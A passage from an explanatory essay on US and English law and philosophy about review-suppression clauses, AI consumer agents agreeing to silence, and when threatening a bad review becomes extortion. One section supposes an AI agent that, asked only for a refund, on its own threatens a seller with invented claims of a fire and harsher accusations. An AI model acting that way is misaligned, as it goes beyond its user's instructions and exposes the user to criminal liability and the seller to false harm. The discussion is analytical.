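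SmileDirectClub denied wrongdoing but settled in June 2023. The *Consent Judgment and Order* (2023) of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia prohibited it from using releases that banned reviews, required customers to delete posts, or stopped them from complaining to regulators. The company paid $500,000 and had to free more than 17,000 customers from those terms, according to the attorney general's announcement, *AG Schwalb Announces SmileDirectClub Must Release Consumers Nationwide From Restrictive Nondisclosure Agreements*. It could still require customers to give up their legal claims and not disclose how much they were paid.

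The order made an exception for customers who were represented by a lawyer in active litigation or received more than $5,000. This sensibly separates serious settlements from routine refunds, such as one for an $80 heater. But the exception goes too far because it covers every term on the list, so the company could in principle pay someone $6,000 not to complain to a regulator. Other laws may still prevent such a term in practice, since the order doesn't permit anything they prohibit.

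### State law and money already owed

California passed a law in 2014, two years before Congress did, that bars contracts for the sale or lease of consumer goods or services from waiving the consumer's right to make statements about the seller or the product. The ban, in Section 1670.8 of the Civil Code, isn't limited to form contracts, so it also applies to individually negotiated sales. Consumers can sue for civil penalties of up to $2,500 for a first violation, up to $5,000 for each later one, and up to $10,000 more if the violation was willful, intentional or reckless. The federal Consumer Review Fairness Act (CRFA) left this law in place, as ZwillGen noted in *Protecting the Right to Criticize* (2017).

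It is unclear whether California's law covers refund releases. Barnes thinks his argument about settlements applies about equally well to that law, because a settlement isn't a contract for a sale. But the law also makes it illegal to "otherwise penalize" a consumer for a protected statement. A buyer could argue that withholding an $80 refund the seller owes is a penalty for leaving the review up.

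Ordinary contract law may also help the buyer. A promise usually binds someone only if they get something in return, and paying an undisputed debt generally doesn't count. If the seller admits it owes the $80, it has given the buyer nothing extra for their silence, but if the two sides honestly disagree about the debt, settling the disagreement counts as something in return. A seller of goods could argue that the release modifies the original sales contract and so needs nothing new in return under the Uniform Commercial Code, which most states follow for such sales. But that argument would make the release look more like part of the sale, and so more likely to fall under the CRFA.

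Even if none of these laws voids a release, it could still create legal trouble for the seller, because the FTC says that paying to remove truthful negative reviews may violate Section 5.

### Does a deal between two agents count as negotiated?

Suppose a consumer's agent and the seller's agent settle the heater dispute in four seconds. The CRFA sets no minimum time for a negotiation. The test is whether the customer had a meaningful opportunity to negotiate the standardized terms, which depends on whether the seller's agent could have changed them. If that agent could raise the refund from $60 to $80 but never drop the promise of silence, the buyer could negotiate only the size of the refund. The finger splint's seller did much the same without an AI agent, raising its offer while still insisting on deletion.

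The seller's records would make it easier to judge whether a silence clause was standardized or negotiated. If 1,000 refund deals contained the same clause and no consumer agent had ever removed it, a court could reasonably call it standardized, even if the conversations varied widely. If some agents had won the full $80 without the clause and others had accepted the clause in exchange for $100, the seller would have a better claim that it had negotiated. Even then, a buyer could object that $80 was the amount owed and the other $20 was payment for silence.

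Under the Act, the opportunity to negotiate must also belong to "such individual", meaning the customer. A seller could argue that people often negotiate through representatives, and that a customer whose lawyer bargained over a clause can't say the seller imposed it. But a lawyer normally tells the client about a clause before accepting it. A user who learns from a log a week later that an AI agent accepted the clause had no real chance to object. No US court has decided whether negotiation between AI agents satisfies the Act.

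### Can an agent promise its user's silence?

State law mostly determines whether the agents made a contract. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999. UETA defines an *electronic agent* as a program or other automated means that can act without a person's review, and its drafters expected that AI might one day make such programs autonomous. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew of their actions or read the terms. A user therefore can't escape the promise merely because software made it.

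Section 14 leaves the effect of a contract's terms to other law, so a clause that is void under the CRFA stays void when two agents agree to it. It gives no test for when an agent has gone beyond what its user wanted. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 protects contracts made by electronic agents as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable" to the person it would bind, but doesn't define that phrase.

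A court could treat the consumer agent as the user's tool. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US case law, computer programs are instruments of the people who use them and can't be legal agents. A user who gives the software access to their email and tells it to settle a dispute would then be responsible for the promises it sends. The Ninth Circuit reasoned similarly when it called Perplexity's shopping assistant a tool, though that case was about access to a website.

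This would be harsh on a user who asked only for a refund. A court could instead apply the rules for human agents, which start with what the user authorized. Someone who says "get my $80 back" probably also authorizes the normal steps in getting a refund, such as sharing the order number or arranging a return, but giving up the right to criticize a company isn't one of those steps. Similarly, in most US states, lawyers can't settle a client's case just because the client hired them to handle it.

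A human agent can also bind the person they represent through *apparent authority*, when that person's own conduct leads the other side to reasonably believe that the agent has permission. Matt Robb's agent negotiated the sale of his keyboard in the first person from his own account, so the buyer had good reason to think that Robb had agreed to the lower price. A heater seller that receives a first-person email from the user's address could make the same argument. That argument would be weaker if the message identified the sender as AI, or if the seller had slipped a lifetime ban on criticism into a refund form because it expected software to accept the term.

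The user may also approve the promise afterward. Someone who reads the release and still keeps the $80 has probably *ratified* it, which makes it as binding as if they had authorized it in advance. Ratification generally requires knowing the important facts, so a user who sees only "refund received" hasn't ratified a silence clause. Once they learn of the clause, they may have to either accept it or return the money, unless the seller already owed them the $80.

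No US court has ruled on whether a consumer's AI agent can bind its user to silence. In the closest well-known decision, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible in 2024 for what its website chatbot had told a customer about refunds. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. That reasoning may not apply to consumers, who have far less control than businesses over how their agents work. A seller that wants an enforceable promise would be safer asking the user to confirm it personally.

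### What a release should never cover

A promise of silence should never stop someone from reporting a problem to a regulator or the police. Some versions of OTA's refund form banned negative comments to any "government entity", and the FTC said in its brief that customers had come to believe they couldn't report the company or cooperate with investigators. The injunction prohibited such terms separately from those that limited reviews, which was a useful precaution because a complaint to the FTC might not count as a "review" under the CRFA.

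A private contract doesn't excuse a witness from obeying a subpoena, and courts generally refuse to enforce promises to withhold evidence. Paying someone to give false testimony or stay away from a trial can be a crime. A consumer agent that accepts a clause banning "any statement to anyone" might leave its user afraid to answer questions they are legally required to answer.

Safety warnings need more protection than many laws give them. A user whose heater smelled of burning plastic should be free to report it to the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal agency that collects reports of dangerous products. The user should also be free to warn the public, because the next buyer is more likely to look at reviews than at the agency's database. Florida voids any part of an agreement that conceals a public hazard, which includes products that have caused injury and are likely to do so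 again. Many states have no such law, and Florida's definition may not cover a product that nearly caused an injury.

A release can settle the refund without restricting any of this. The buyer can give up further claims over the $80 and agree to keep the amount confidential, as the SmileDirectClub order allowed, and still leave the review up.

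## When does threatening a bad review become extortion?

The FTC review rule and the CRFA hardly restrict buyers, but extortion law still applies to them. A buyer who demands money and threatens a bad review can commit a crime even if the review would be true. Much depends on whether the seller owes the money, and the rules vary by state.

The federal law that best fits a review threat is 18 U.S.C. § 875(d), which carries up to two years in prison. Prosecutors have to show that the defendant sent a message across state lines threatening a person's property or reputation, meant it as a threat, and intended to extort money or something else of value. Suppose a buyer in Ohio emails a heater seller in Texas, "Refund me or I'll post one star." Any dispute would be over whether the buyer intended to extort, because the statute doesn't define "extort."

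Telling the truth is often no defense to a charge of extortion. In *United States v. Jackson* (1999), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, called this an established principle. It cited the conviction of a man who had threatened to send a genuine tape of an affair to his victim's employer. Extortion law is about forcing people to pay, and a true accusation can do that as well as a false one. A buyer may therefore be free to publish a review but not to demand money for withholding it, a combination that has long puzzled philosophers.

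### Threats to collect a debt

An honest buyer's main protection is the claim-of-right defense. Many states base their rules on the Model Penal Code, a template published by the American Law Institute in 1962. Section 223.4 treats extortion as a form of theft and lists the threats that count, such as accusing someone of a crime or exposing a damaging secret. Lumen Learning's *11.2 Extortion, Robbery, and Receiving Stolen Property* quotes the defense, which applies if the defendant "honestly claimed" the money as restitution for harm done in the circumstances that the threatened accusation or exposure concerns, or as payment for property or lawful services. The heater's buyer wants restitution for a broken heater and threatens to write about it, so the defense seems to fit.

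Threats of bad reviews don't fit neatly into the lists of threats in extortion statutes. *Theft by Extortion*, from the Northern Mariana Islands, covers threats to reveal secrets that would damage someone's "business repute". A faulty heater may not be a secret, especially if other buyers have already complained. The Pennsylvania General Assembly also included threats to "inflict any other harm which would not benefit the actor", but its restitution defense doesn't apply to them. Read literally, the statute could deny a buyer the defense because the threat was too mild to involve a secret. The Model Penal Code has a separate defense for anyone who takes property under an honest claim of right, which would probably protect the buyer in states that adopted it.

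Other states word the defense differently. FindLaw's *Delaware Code Title 11. Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 847* gives a broad defense to people who believe in good faith that they have a right to take the property in the way they did. The Hawaii State Legislature requires defendants to have believed that the threatened exposure was true and to have intended only to get what they were due. A buyer in Hawaii who wanted to punish the seller as well as get the $80 might not qualify.

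New York's statutory defense to extortion is narrower still. The New York State Senate's *Larceny; defenses* allows it only when the threat is that someone will be charged with a crime. The defendant must have reasonably believed the charge was true and wanted only to have the wrong put right. Under that wording, a buyer who threatens to have the seller charged with fraud has a defense that a buyer who threatens a one-star review lacks. The second buyer could still argue that getting one's own money back isn't larceny, because larceny means wrongfully taking someone else's property.

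### The defective product in *Jackson*

The best-known federal decision on claims of right involved Autumn Jackson, a 22-year-old who said she was the daughter of the entertainer Bill Cosby. She demanded $40 million from him and threatened to sell her story to the tabloids if he didn't pay. One tabloid had offered $25,000. The trial judge told the jury that it made no difference whether Cosby owed her anything, and the jury convicted her.

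The Second Circuit held that the instruction was wrong because some threats to a person's reputation are legitimate, even when the speaker offers to stay silent for money. It gave the example of a buyer who threatens to complain to a consumer protection agency, sue, or go to a consumer-affairs television program unless the manufacturer honors its warranty on an allegedly defective product. The television program is the closest to an online review because it also warns other shoppers.

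Under the court's test, a threat is wrongful if the person making it has no claim of right to the money and couldn't reasonably believe otherwise, or if the threat has no connection, or *nexus*, to a plausible claim. The court looked at what would happen if the person carried out the threat. A buyer who makes a justified complaint in public may well get a refund as a result, but someone who publishes a secret about an affair can no longer demand money for keeping it. The court also worried that a blackmailer can always come back for more. A buyer's claim for $80, by contrast, ends once the seller pays it.

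That reasoning suits the heater case well, but two things weaken it as a precedent. The court used the defective product only as an example and wasn't deciding a dispute about one. The same court had also written in 1942 that threats to reputation were "no proper means for determining a controversy". Jackson gained nothing from the ruling, because the court reversed itself on the outcome five months later. According to Mintz (2019), it did so because no rational jury could have found that she had a plausible claim to $40 million.

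### California's stricter rule

California courts have held since 1918 that a genuine debt doesn't excuse extortion. Public.Law's *Penal Code section 519* lists the threats that can amount to extortion, which include threats to accuse someone of a crime, expose a secret, impute "disgrace" to them, or do an "unlawful injury" to a person or their property.

The leading modern case is the California Supreme Court's 2006 decision in *Flatley v. Mauro*. Dean Mauro, a lawyer, wrote to the dancer Michael Flatley that his client would publicly accuse Flatley of rape unless he settled. Mauro also hinted at unrelated tax and immigration violations. He later demanded "seven figures" and warned that the story would follow Flatley on tour. The court held that this was extortion as a matter of law, whether or not the accusations were true, and that sending the threat through a lawyer didn't make it legal.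 Having a consumer agent send a threat probably wouldn't make it legal either.

The $80 debt would therefore do little to protect the heater's buyer if the threat is on California's list. A threat to post an honest review saying "it died after a week" arguably isn't on the list, because the review accuses the seller of no crime and any injury it causes is lawful. Threatening to write "This company cheats its customers" comes closer to a threat of disgrace. "We will report your fraud to the police" is an accusation of crime, so an agent that adds it to make a refund request sound firmer puts its user in much greater danger.

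The California Supreme Court stressed that the facts in Flatley's case were extreme, and wrote that belligerent negotiation isn't necessarily extortion, even when it includes threats to publicize wrongdoing. In *Flickinger v. Finwall* (2022), the California Court of Appeal interpreted the ruling narrowly. But in *Falcon Brands v. Mousavi & Lee* (2022), the Court of Appeal allowed an extortion claim over a lawyer's "escalating series of threats" by email. The court considered the messages in context, so an agent that writes more harshly each time the seller refuses is a concern.

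### Why Yelp's victory may not help buyers

The Ninth Circuit's decision in *Boris Levitt v. Yelp! Inc* (2014), also about California law, was more permissive. Small businesses alleged that Yelp had manipulated their reviews to make them buy advertising. Tracy Chan, a dentist, said that nine five-star reviews disappeared within three days of her turning down a sales call, which cut her rating from five stars to three. She bought advertising, and the rating rose to four.

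The court held that even if Yelp had done this, it was at most "hard bargaining". Chan had no right to positive reviews on Yelp's site, and Yelp was entitled to charge for advertising. To prove extortion by economic threat, the court said, a business must show that it had an existing right to be free from the harm or that the other side had no right to seek payment for what it was offering. Otherwise, people may generally threaten to do what they may lawfully do.

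This could help the heater's buyer, because the seller has no right to be free from honest reviews and the buyer has a right to seek the $80. But Yelp was selling advertising, which presumably had some value apart from the threat, while a buyer who asks for an extra $500 offers only silence. That silence is worth money to the heater's seller, who in the earlier example could afford up to $167 for each deletion, but if that were enough to make the payment legitimate, almost all blackmail would be legal.

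The Ninth Circuit also considered only economic fear, not a threat to impute disgrace. It noted that the California cases rejecting a claim of right hadn't involved economic threats, so the defense may still apply to those. The businesses hadn't alleged that Yelp threatened them directly, whereas an agent that writes "refund or one star" is making an explicit threat. State courts also don't have to follow a federal court's reading of state law.

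One state appeals court has since been more receptive to a business's complaint. *Extortion Claims Against Ripoff Report Can Proceed* (2025), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, describes a lawsuit against the operator of a complaint site. The operator tried to have the suit thrown out early as an attack on protected speech. The court refused because the claim concerned alleged extortion, not the hosting of a negative report. It hasn't decided whether any extortion took place.

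### The English test for blackmail

England and Wales cover these threats with a single offense, blackmail, which carries a maximum sentence of 14 years. Section 21 of the *Theft Act 1968* defines blackmail as an "unwarranted demand with menaces" made for gain or to cause someone a loss. A demand is unwarranted unless the person making it believes both that they have reasonable grounds for it and that the menaces are "a proper means of reinforcing" it.

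The test is what the person actually believed, so a mistaken buyer can be innocent. For example, the Amazon buyer who may have mistaken a date of manufacture for an expiry date didn't commit blackmail if they honestly believed that the seller owed a refund and that warning of a bad review was a fair way to press for it. Under the test in *Jackson*, by contrast, the belief that the seller owed the money would have to be reasonable.

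The requirement about means is harder to apply, since even sellers disagree about whether warning them of a bad review is extortion. A jury would have to decide what this particular buyer thought. The legal guide *Blackmail* explains that a demand can be implied by its context, so polite wording might not help. Making the demand is itself the offense, so a buyer can commit it without receiving any money.

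### Five versions of the heater threat

The table applies these tests to five threats against the heater's seller. The judgments are approximate, since few courts have considered anything like them.

| Threat | *Jackson* test | Model Penal Code states | California | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund the $80 or I post an honest review | Probably lawful | Probably lawful | Unsettled | Lawful if the buyer believes the threat is proper |
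| Pay $580 or I post an honest review | Extortion, unless the buyer has a plausible claim to $580 | Extortion, unless the buyer honestly claims $580 | Risky | Blackmail, unless the buyer believes both demand and threat are justified |
| Refund the $80 or I write that it caught fire | Probably extortion | Probably extortion | Probably extortion | Probably blackmail |
| Refund the $80 or I reveal the owner's affair | Extortion | Probably extortion | Extortion | Probably blackmail |
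| Refund each of us $80 or we all post honest reviews | Probably lawful | Probably lawful | Unsettled | Lawful if each buyer believes the threat is proper |

A buyer can have good grounds for demanding more than the purchase price. The heater might have burned a carpet, and some state consumer laws let buyers recover two or three times their loss. The difficult cases involve people who are sincere but wrong. Kiplinger's *What to Do When an Unhappy Customer Threatens to Ruin Your Rep* describes Rudy, a diner who was convinced that a restaurant had served him sirloin instead of filet mignon. He demanded $500 and threatened an online campaign. The columnist told him that this was extortion and that he had no basis for his belief. Rudy's sincerity might give him a defense under the Model Penal Code, but not if a court also required his belief to be reasonable.

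A consumer agent could put many users in Rudy's position. If it tells a user that the law entitles them to $580 and the user trusts it, the user's belief is honest. Courts haven't decided whether it is reasonable to rely on a chatbot's legal advice when making such a demand.

It also matters who would get the extra money. In *United States v. Avenatti* (2023), the Second Circuit upheld the extortion convictions of Michael Avenatti, a lawyer who represented a youth basketball coach in a dispute with Nike. Avenatti threatened bad publicity unless Nike paid the coach $1.5 million and also hired Avenatti for an investigation costing many millions more. Even if Nike owed the coach something, it didn't owe Avenatti that job. A company that ran consumer agents would be in a similar position if it demanded its own fee from the seller for staying silent.

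The threat to invent a fire has some connection to the buyer's real claim to $80, since both concern the same heater. It still fails because the Second Circuit was thinking of a consumer whose complaint is accurate. Under the approach in the Yelp case, a seller could also argue that it has a right to be free from false statements, though the Ninth Circuit left that question open. The owner's affair has nothing to do with the heater. Utah charged a man with attempted theft by extortion for threatening to post unflattering information about a businessman unless he received $500,000, according to the Utah Attorney General's Office (2020). A demand for $80 that was really owed would be more sympathetic, but the debt wouldn't justify exposing the affair.

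Buyers keep their individual claims when they act together. Statutes on the Model Penal Code pattern make it extortion to threaten a boycott or other "collective unofficial action" when the money isn't for the group that the organizer claims to represent. That provision therefore shouldn't apply to thirty buyers who each want their own $80, but it would apply to an organizer who keeps the money. The case is very different if one person controls all thirty accounts, because then at least 29 of the reviews are false. The Google review scams work this way. Hospitality Net's *Restaurants Face an Extortion Threat* describes one in which criminals asked restaurants for a $75 gift card to remove one-star ratings.

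### Prosecutions and lawsuits

In the clearest prosecution over threatened reviews, the defendant was an online marketer, William Stanley, who had worked on a Dallas firm's search results and reputation. After the relationship ended, he threatened to post false and damaging comments about the firm unless it sent him money. The firm paid him $29,556 in four transfers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Search Engine Optimizer Sentenced to More than Three Years in Federal Prison*, the government said it could prove that he had done similar things to about 40 to 45 victims. He pleaded guilty under the Hobbs Act, a federal law against extortion with a 20-year maximum, and received 37 months in prison. In a later case, the Department of Justice said that he had begun planning revenge while still in prison and then posted more false or derogatory reviews of the firm.

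Ordinary buyers seem to face complaints in the press rather than criminal charges. In 2012 a diner in Sacramento said he had food poisoning and asked for his money back. The owner, quoted in Fox News' *Scammers threaten businesses with bad online reviews*, said the man then threatened that he and his girlfriend would post scathing Yelp reviews, and that he would report the restaurant to the health department, unless he got a $100 gift card for another restaurant. The owner refused. The review that followed was negative but didn't mention food poisoning, which casts doubt on the original complaint. Consumerist's *Diner Demands $100 Gift Card To Not Post Negative Yelp Review* (2012) adds that the restaurant had offered a gift card instead of a cash refund, so the two sides may have remembered the negotiation differently.

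In Australia, customers of a Gold Coast cafe paid without complaint and later threatened bad reviews unless they got cash refunds, according to the State Library of Queensland's *Diners threaten Gold Coast cafe with bad reviews* (2017). Neither restaurant's story is known to have ended in a prosecution, and there is no well-known conviction of an ordinary buyer for threatening an honest review.

The rarity of prosecutions is weak evidence that such threats are legal. An $80 dispute is rarely worth a prosecutor's time, and a seller who pays usually wants to forget the matter. Civil suits are also uncommon, partly because in some places it's unclear whether a victim can sue for extortion. The Ninth Circuit, for example, declined to decide whether California recognizes such a claim.

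### Defamation

A seller is more likely to sue over a review that has already appeared. Defamation generally requires a false statement of fact, made at least carelessly, that reaches a third party and harms the subject's reputation. Truth is a complete defense to defamation, though often not to extortion. An email threatening to post a made-up story about a fire may already be extortion, but it isn't defamation while only the seller has read it. Posting the story could add a defamation claim.

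Opinions carry less risk than factual claims, as they do under the FTC review rule. If an agent invents a burned carpet and posts the review under the user's name, the user may be liable for not having read it, and the risk grows if they leave it up after learning it is wrong. Sellers can also sue for *trade libel*, which covers false statements about the quality of goods. They usually have to prove that they lost money and that the writer knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility.

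A reviewer can be sued even if the review is accurate. A plaintiff in New York State court sued a woman over her online review in September 2023. She updated the review to mention the lawsuit and asked the court to dismiss it under New York's *anti-SLAPP* law, which lets judges dismiss weak lawsuits over public speech early. Many states have such laws, and some make the losing plaintiff pay the reviewer's lawyer. In a state without one, a reviewer may have to pay for a long defense of a true statement, even about a purchase as small as an $80 heater.

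### When the agent makes the threat on its own

Suppose a user tells an agent only "get my money back", and the agent writes to the seller, "Pay $580 or we will post that your heater caught fire." The agent can't commit a crime, because the law doesn't treat it as a person. Whether the user has committed one depends on what they knew and wanted.

A user who didn't know the agent would threaten anyone lacks the intent that extortion requires, although under contract law the agent's promises may bind a user who never read them. A user who approves a draft threat is responsible for it, as is one who tells the agent to "scare them into paying" and leaves the wording to the software. Other users may suspect what the agent is doing and avoid looking at the log. US courts can treat someone who deliberately avoids learning the truth as if they knew it. If the agent threatened the last three sellers,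 its user would find it hard to claim they didn't expect it to threaten the fourth.

The case of Boris Sabas, Autumn Jackson's co-defendant, gives some idea of how much involvement is enough for a conviction. The Second Circuit said that being present and knowing about a scheme doesn't by itself make someone a conspirator. But Sabas had listened to the plans, driven the others to the airport, lent his credit card for their return tickets and hidden documents from the FBI, and the court thought a jury could convict him on this evidence. By analogy, a user who merely sees the agent's threat has done less than one who replies to the seller with bank details for the $580. The comparison is imperfect because Sabas was helping human conspirators, and a user can't conspire with software. A prosecutor would more likely argue that the user had adopted the threat and used the agent as a tool.

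A user might read the message only after it was sent and then keep the money. Under § 875(d), the crime is complete when someone sends the threat with the necessary intent, so learning about it later can't supply an intent that was missing. The contract rule of ratification doesn't make someone guilty of a past crime either. But if the user reads the threat while the seller is still deciding, and then presses for payment without withdrawing it, that is new conduct with full knowledge of the threat.

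Keeping the proceeds can be a separate crime. Stanley's sister, Lynn Faust, pleaded guilty to receiving the proceeds of extortion and aiding and abetting, which carried a maximum sentence of three years, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The federal offense requires that the money came from certain crimes and that the recipient knew it was unlawfully obtained. Faust helped run the business and received money from a human extortionist. But if an AI agent made the threat and no person intended it, there may have been no extortion, and so no proceeds of a crime.

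No US court has ruled on that argument, and a user would be unwise to rely on it for the whole $580. The seller already owed $80 before the agent wrote. The other $500 came only from the threat, and even if keeping it isn't a crime, the seller could sue to recover it as a payment made under duress.

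## Is it wrong to bargain with a truthful review?

A review threat can be legal and still be wrong. The buyer of the broken heater is allowed to post an honest review, to post nothing, and to ask the seller for $80. Lawyers and philosophers have argued for decades about how combining permissible acts like these could be wrong. They call this the *puzzle of blackmail*. Their usual example is someone who learns of a married man's affair and demands $10,000 to keep it from his wife.

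In his review of the debate, *Blackmail* (2011), the legal philosopher Mitchell Berman points out that such a demand contains a threat to speak, an offer to stay silent and a condition the other person must meet, any of which could make it wrong. In the heater case, the threatened review is honest and the seller owes the $80, so if the demand is wrong, the most likely reason is the offer of silence. If the buyer demands $580, the condition is a problem too.

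### Leverage that belongs to other people

In *Unraveling the Paradox of Blackmail* (1984), the law professor James Lindgren argued that blackmailers bargain with something that isn't theirs. A blackmailer who takes money to hide a husband's affair from his wife gives up her interest in knowing about it for his own gain. "What right has he to make money by settling other people's claims?" Lindgren asked, in a passage that Berman quotes.

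In the heater case, the other people are the shoppers who would read the review. The seller fears the review because of how they would react, which is why it could afford to pay up to $167 for a deletion in the earlier example. But the buyer also has a direct interest in the dispute, since the $80 is theirs. If the buyer demands $580, Lindgren's objection applies fully to the other $500, because the buyer has no claim to it and could get it only by using the shoppers' reaction as leverage. The objection also applies to the $80 to some extent, if the buyer gives up the review to get it.

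Berman objects that Lindgren never explained why using other people's leverage is wrong, which Lindgren conceded. If shoppers have a claim to the warning in a bad review, a buyer who never writes one seems to wrong them too, and few people would accept that. Lindgren's theory therefore has to explain why selling a warning is worse than never giving one.

### Paying only for relief

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick described what he called *unproductive exchanges*. Suppose your neighbor has the right to put up a structure that you would hate. If they actually want the structure, paying them to drop the plan is an ordinary trade. If they made the plan only to get you to pay them to drop it, you are paying to avoid a problem that wouldn't otherwise exist, and you end up no better off than if you had no neighbor. *Blackmail, Unproductive Exchanges, Fraud and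 the Libertarian Theory of Voluntariness* (Wysocki, 2024) describes such a payment as a mere transfer of money.

A buyer who considers writing a review only because the seller might pay to stop it resembles the neighbor with the sham plan. But it would be unfair to compare the seller's position with what it would be if the two had never met, because the seller has taken $80 for a heater that doesn't work. Returning the money undoes a bad sale, while paying an extra $500 would get the seller only relief from the threatened review.

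Scholars disagree about how Nozick meant to use this idea. Wysocki thinks Nozick considered unproductiveness reason enough to prohibit an exchange. Berman thinks Nozick was working out how much the state should compensate people when it forbids something they were entitled to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* also say that Nozick allowed the suppression of blackmail as long as the blackmailer was compensated. On Berman's reading, the compensation for giving up an unproductive exchange only has to leave the person no worse off. A buyer loses almost nothing by not posting, so they would deserve almost nothing for their silence, even if it was worth $167 to the seller.

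Nozick's test treats a buyer who sincerely meant to warn shoppers, but took money to stay silent, more leniently than one who would never have posted. This is an odd result for shoppers, because only the sincere buyer's deal deprives them of a review they would have read. The test covers only the two people making the exchange, so it doesn't show what is wrong with taking money to withhold a real warning.

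### Wasted effort

Two lawyers, Douglas Ginsburg and Paul Shechtman, argued that blackmail wastes resources, and the economist Ronald Coase endorsed their argument in his 1988 lecture *Blackmail*. In their example, someone spends $200 uncovering a secret, then collects $300 to keep it quiet. The $200 is wasted because the effort it paid for produces nothing, while the $300 only changes hands.

The heater's buyer found the fault by accident while using it. Ginsburg and Shechtman argued that even when someone learns a secret by accident, carrying out the threat to reveal it is a waste, because its only purpose is to make the next threat more believable. Berman replies that carrying out a threat usually takes very few resources and that people also do it out of spite. A better reply for reviews is that a review posted after the seller refuses a deal is useful to shoppers.

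Another economist, Steven Shavell, worried that legal blackmail would make people take too many precautions against embarrassment. This worry doesn't apply to heaters either, since customers want sellers to take more precautions against selling broken ones.

The waste argument does distinguish between the two demands, though. Someone who buys heaters to look for faults earns nothing if they only get the purchase price back. At $580 per faulty heater, looking for faults becomes a business, and shoppers never hear about the faults it finds.

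### What the offer of silence reveals

Berman's own theory treats the demand as evidence about the person making it. He starts from the principle that knowingly harming someone is wrong unless you have thought seriously about it and reasonably believe the harm is justified. Telling a woman about her husband's affair causes serious harm, but it can be right if you believe she ought to know. Someone who offers to hide the affair for $10,000 probably doesn't believe that, or hasn't thought seriously about it. So the blackmailer is probably threatening to do something wrong, even though a worried friend could rightly tell her the same thing.

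This reasoning is weaker for a heater review. Berman writes that if there is no serious moral reason against revealing something, an offer to keep it quiet shows nothing important about the person who makes it. People who sell to the public have to expect honest reviews, so a buyer hardly needs a special justification to post one.

It also matters whether meeting the demand would remove the reason for speaking. Berman imagines someone who threatens to reveal that a congressman who supports anti-gay laws is gay, unless he changes his position. If he does, he is no longer a hypocrite and there is less reason to expose him, so the offer of silence is consistent with a sincere motive. Similarly, if a heater review complains that the seller refuses refunds, a refund removes the reason for that complaint. It doesn't remove the reason to tell shoppers that the heater stopped working within a week,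 and an extra $500 has nothing to do with either complaint.

A buyer might insist that the seller deserves to lose $580. Berman accepts that such a belief, if sincere, could in rare cases justify a demand. But he doubts that someone who gets to keep the money will stop at what the other person deserves, and thinks that person would also need to explain why they are the right one to punish anyone.

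Berman's theory assumes that a person's beliefs or motives can make an act wrong. *Blackmail, Subjectivity and Culpability* notes that moral philosophers have strongly criticized a related idea about intentions, but argues that harmful intentions can still matter in extortion. Westen (2012), in *Why the Paradox of Blackmail Is So Hard to Resolve*, thinks lawmakers misapply motive when they punish someone who reasonably believes they are choosing the lesser evil. However, an experiment in *Testing Competing Theories* (2013) found that ordinary people's judgments about blackmail fitted Berman's theory and the Model Penal Code better than the rival theories. This gives his view some support, though many people can share the same mistake.

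Consumer agents make the evidence harder to interpret. If a user asked only for a refund and the agent brought up a review on its own, the message isn't evidence of what the user believes. Berman thinks people have a duty to reflect before doing something they know could harm someone, but this user may not know there is anything to reflect on.

### Is the seller facing a threat or an offer?

In his 1969 article *Coercion*, Nozick distinguished threats from offers by comparing them with a *baseline*, meaning how things would otherwise go. A threat would leave the other person worse off than the baseline, while an offer would not. His baseline combined what people could expect to happen with what morality requires, and he usually gave priority to morality when the two differed. Alan Wertheimer also used a moral baseline in his 1987 book *Coercion*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of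 Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, he thought that several baselines could be useful and that the choice depends on what is at issue.

The two parts of Nozick's baseline, what is expected and what is morally required, conflict in the earlier heater example. Of the 100 people whose heaters failed, 70 never posted a review, so the seller could expect any one of them not to post. Compared with that expectation, "refund or one star" is a threat. But the seller has no moral right to keep the $80 or to have shoppers stay unaware of the fault. An honest review takes away nothing the seller was entitled to, so on the moral baseline the buyer is offering it a favor.

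The moral baseline is more convincing here, because a seller shouldn't gain a right to silence just because past customers kept quiet. The encyclopedia's notes describe a similar problem with a theory that implies Smith coerces Jones, who disapproves of Smith's television watching, if Smith offers to change the habit for a fee. *Coercion, Threats, and the Puzzle of Blackmail* (1996) takes the stricter view that threats are wrong unless justified, though they often are justified. The heater's buyer could meet that standard by pointing to the seller's refusal to pay a debt.

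The answer depends on what the seller is entitled to. Sellers are entitled not to be lied about, so threatening to report a fire that never happened counts as a threat on either baseline. The seller in *Review Extortion* was entitled to get the item back if it gave a refund, so the buyer had no basis for demanding to keep both the item and the money. But the seller wasn't entitled to a good rating.

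By this reasoning, even a demand for $580 isn't coercive if the threatened review is honest. It may still be *exploitation*, which means taking unfair advantage of someone's weak position. Berman discusses the example of someone who owns the last available baseball signed by Babe Ruth. The owner has a right to keep the ball, but cruelly charges the parent of a dying boy $6,000 for it, which is all the money the parent has.

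A reviewer is in a similar position, since only the reviewer can sell their silence. Berman suggests that the law could limit the price in such cases to what other people would pay. If a tabloid would pay $1,000 for an embarrassing photo, the photographer could offer it to the celebrity for $1,000 but not for much more. Hardly anyone else would pay for an honest review of a space heater, so its market price is roughly zero, and the reviewer can justify asking only for what the seller already owes them.

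### A large retailer and a one-person shop

A large retailer and a one-person shop have the same obligation to refund a broken heater, and neither is entitled to the buyer's silence. But the same threat of a bad review puts far more pressure on the shop. A one-star review barely changes the average of a retailer with 20,000 ratings, but it lowers the average of a shop with nine five-star reviews from 5.0 to 4.6.

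Wertheimer thought coercion requires both a wrongful proposal and the lack of any reasonable alternative to giving in. The shop's owner may have no reasonable alternative, but that isn't enough to make an honest demand for $80 coercive. Otherwise, a struggling business could call it coercion whenever a customer firmly asked for a refund.

The seller's size matters more when the buyer could be wrong. Suppose the heater works but the buyer's wall socket doesn't. A retailer can investigate the complaint and refuse to pay, but a shop owner may pay $80 they don't owe because one bad review would cost them more. The buyer therefore has more reason to check the facts and ask politely before pressuring an owner who can't afford to argue. A retailer has less reason to complain about a blunt email if it has already ignored three polite ones.

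### The case for letting buyers trade

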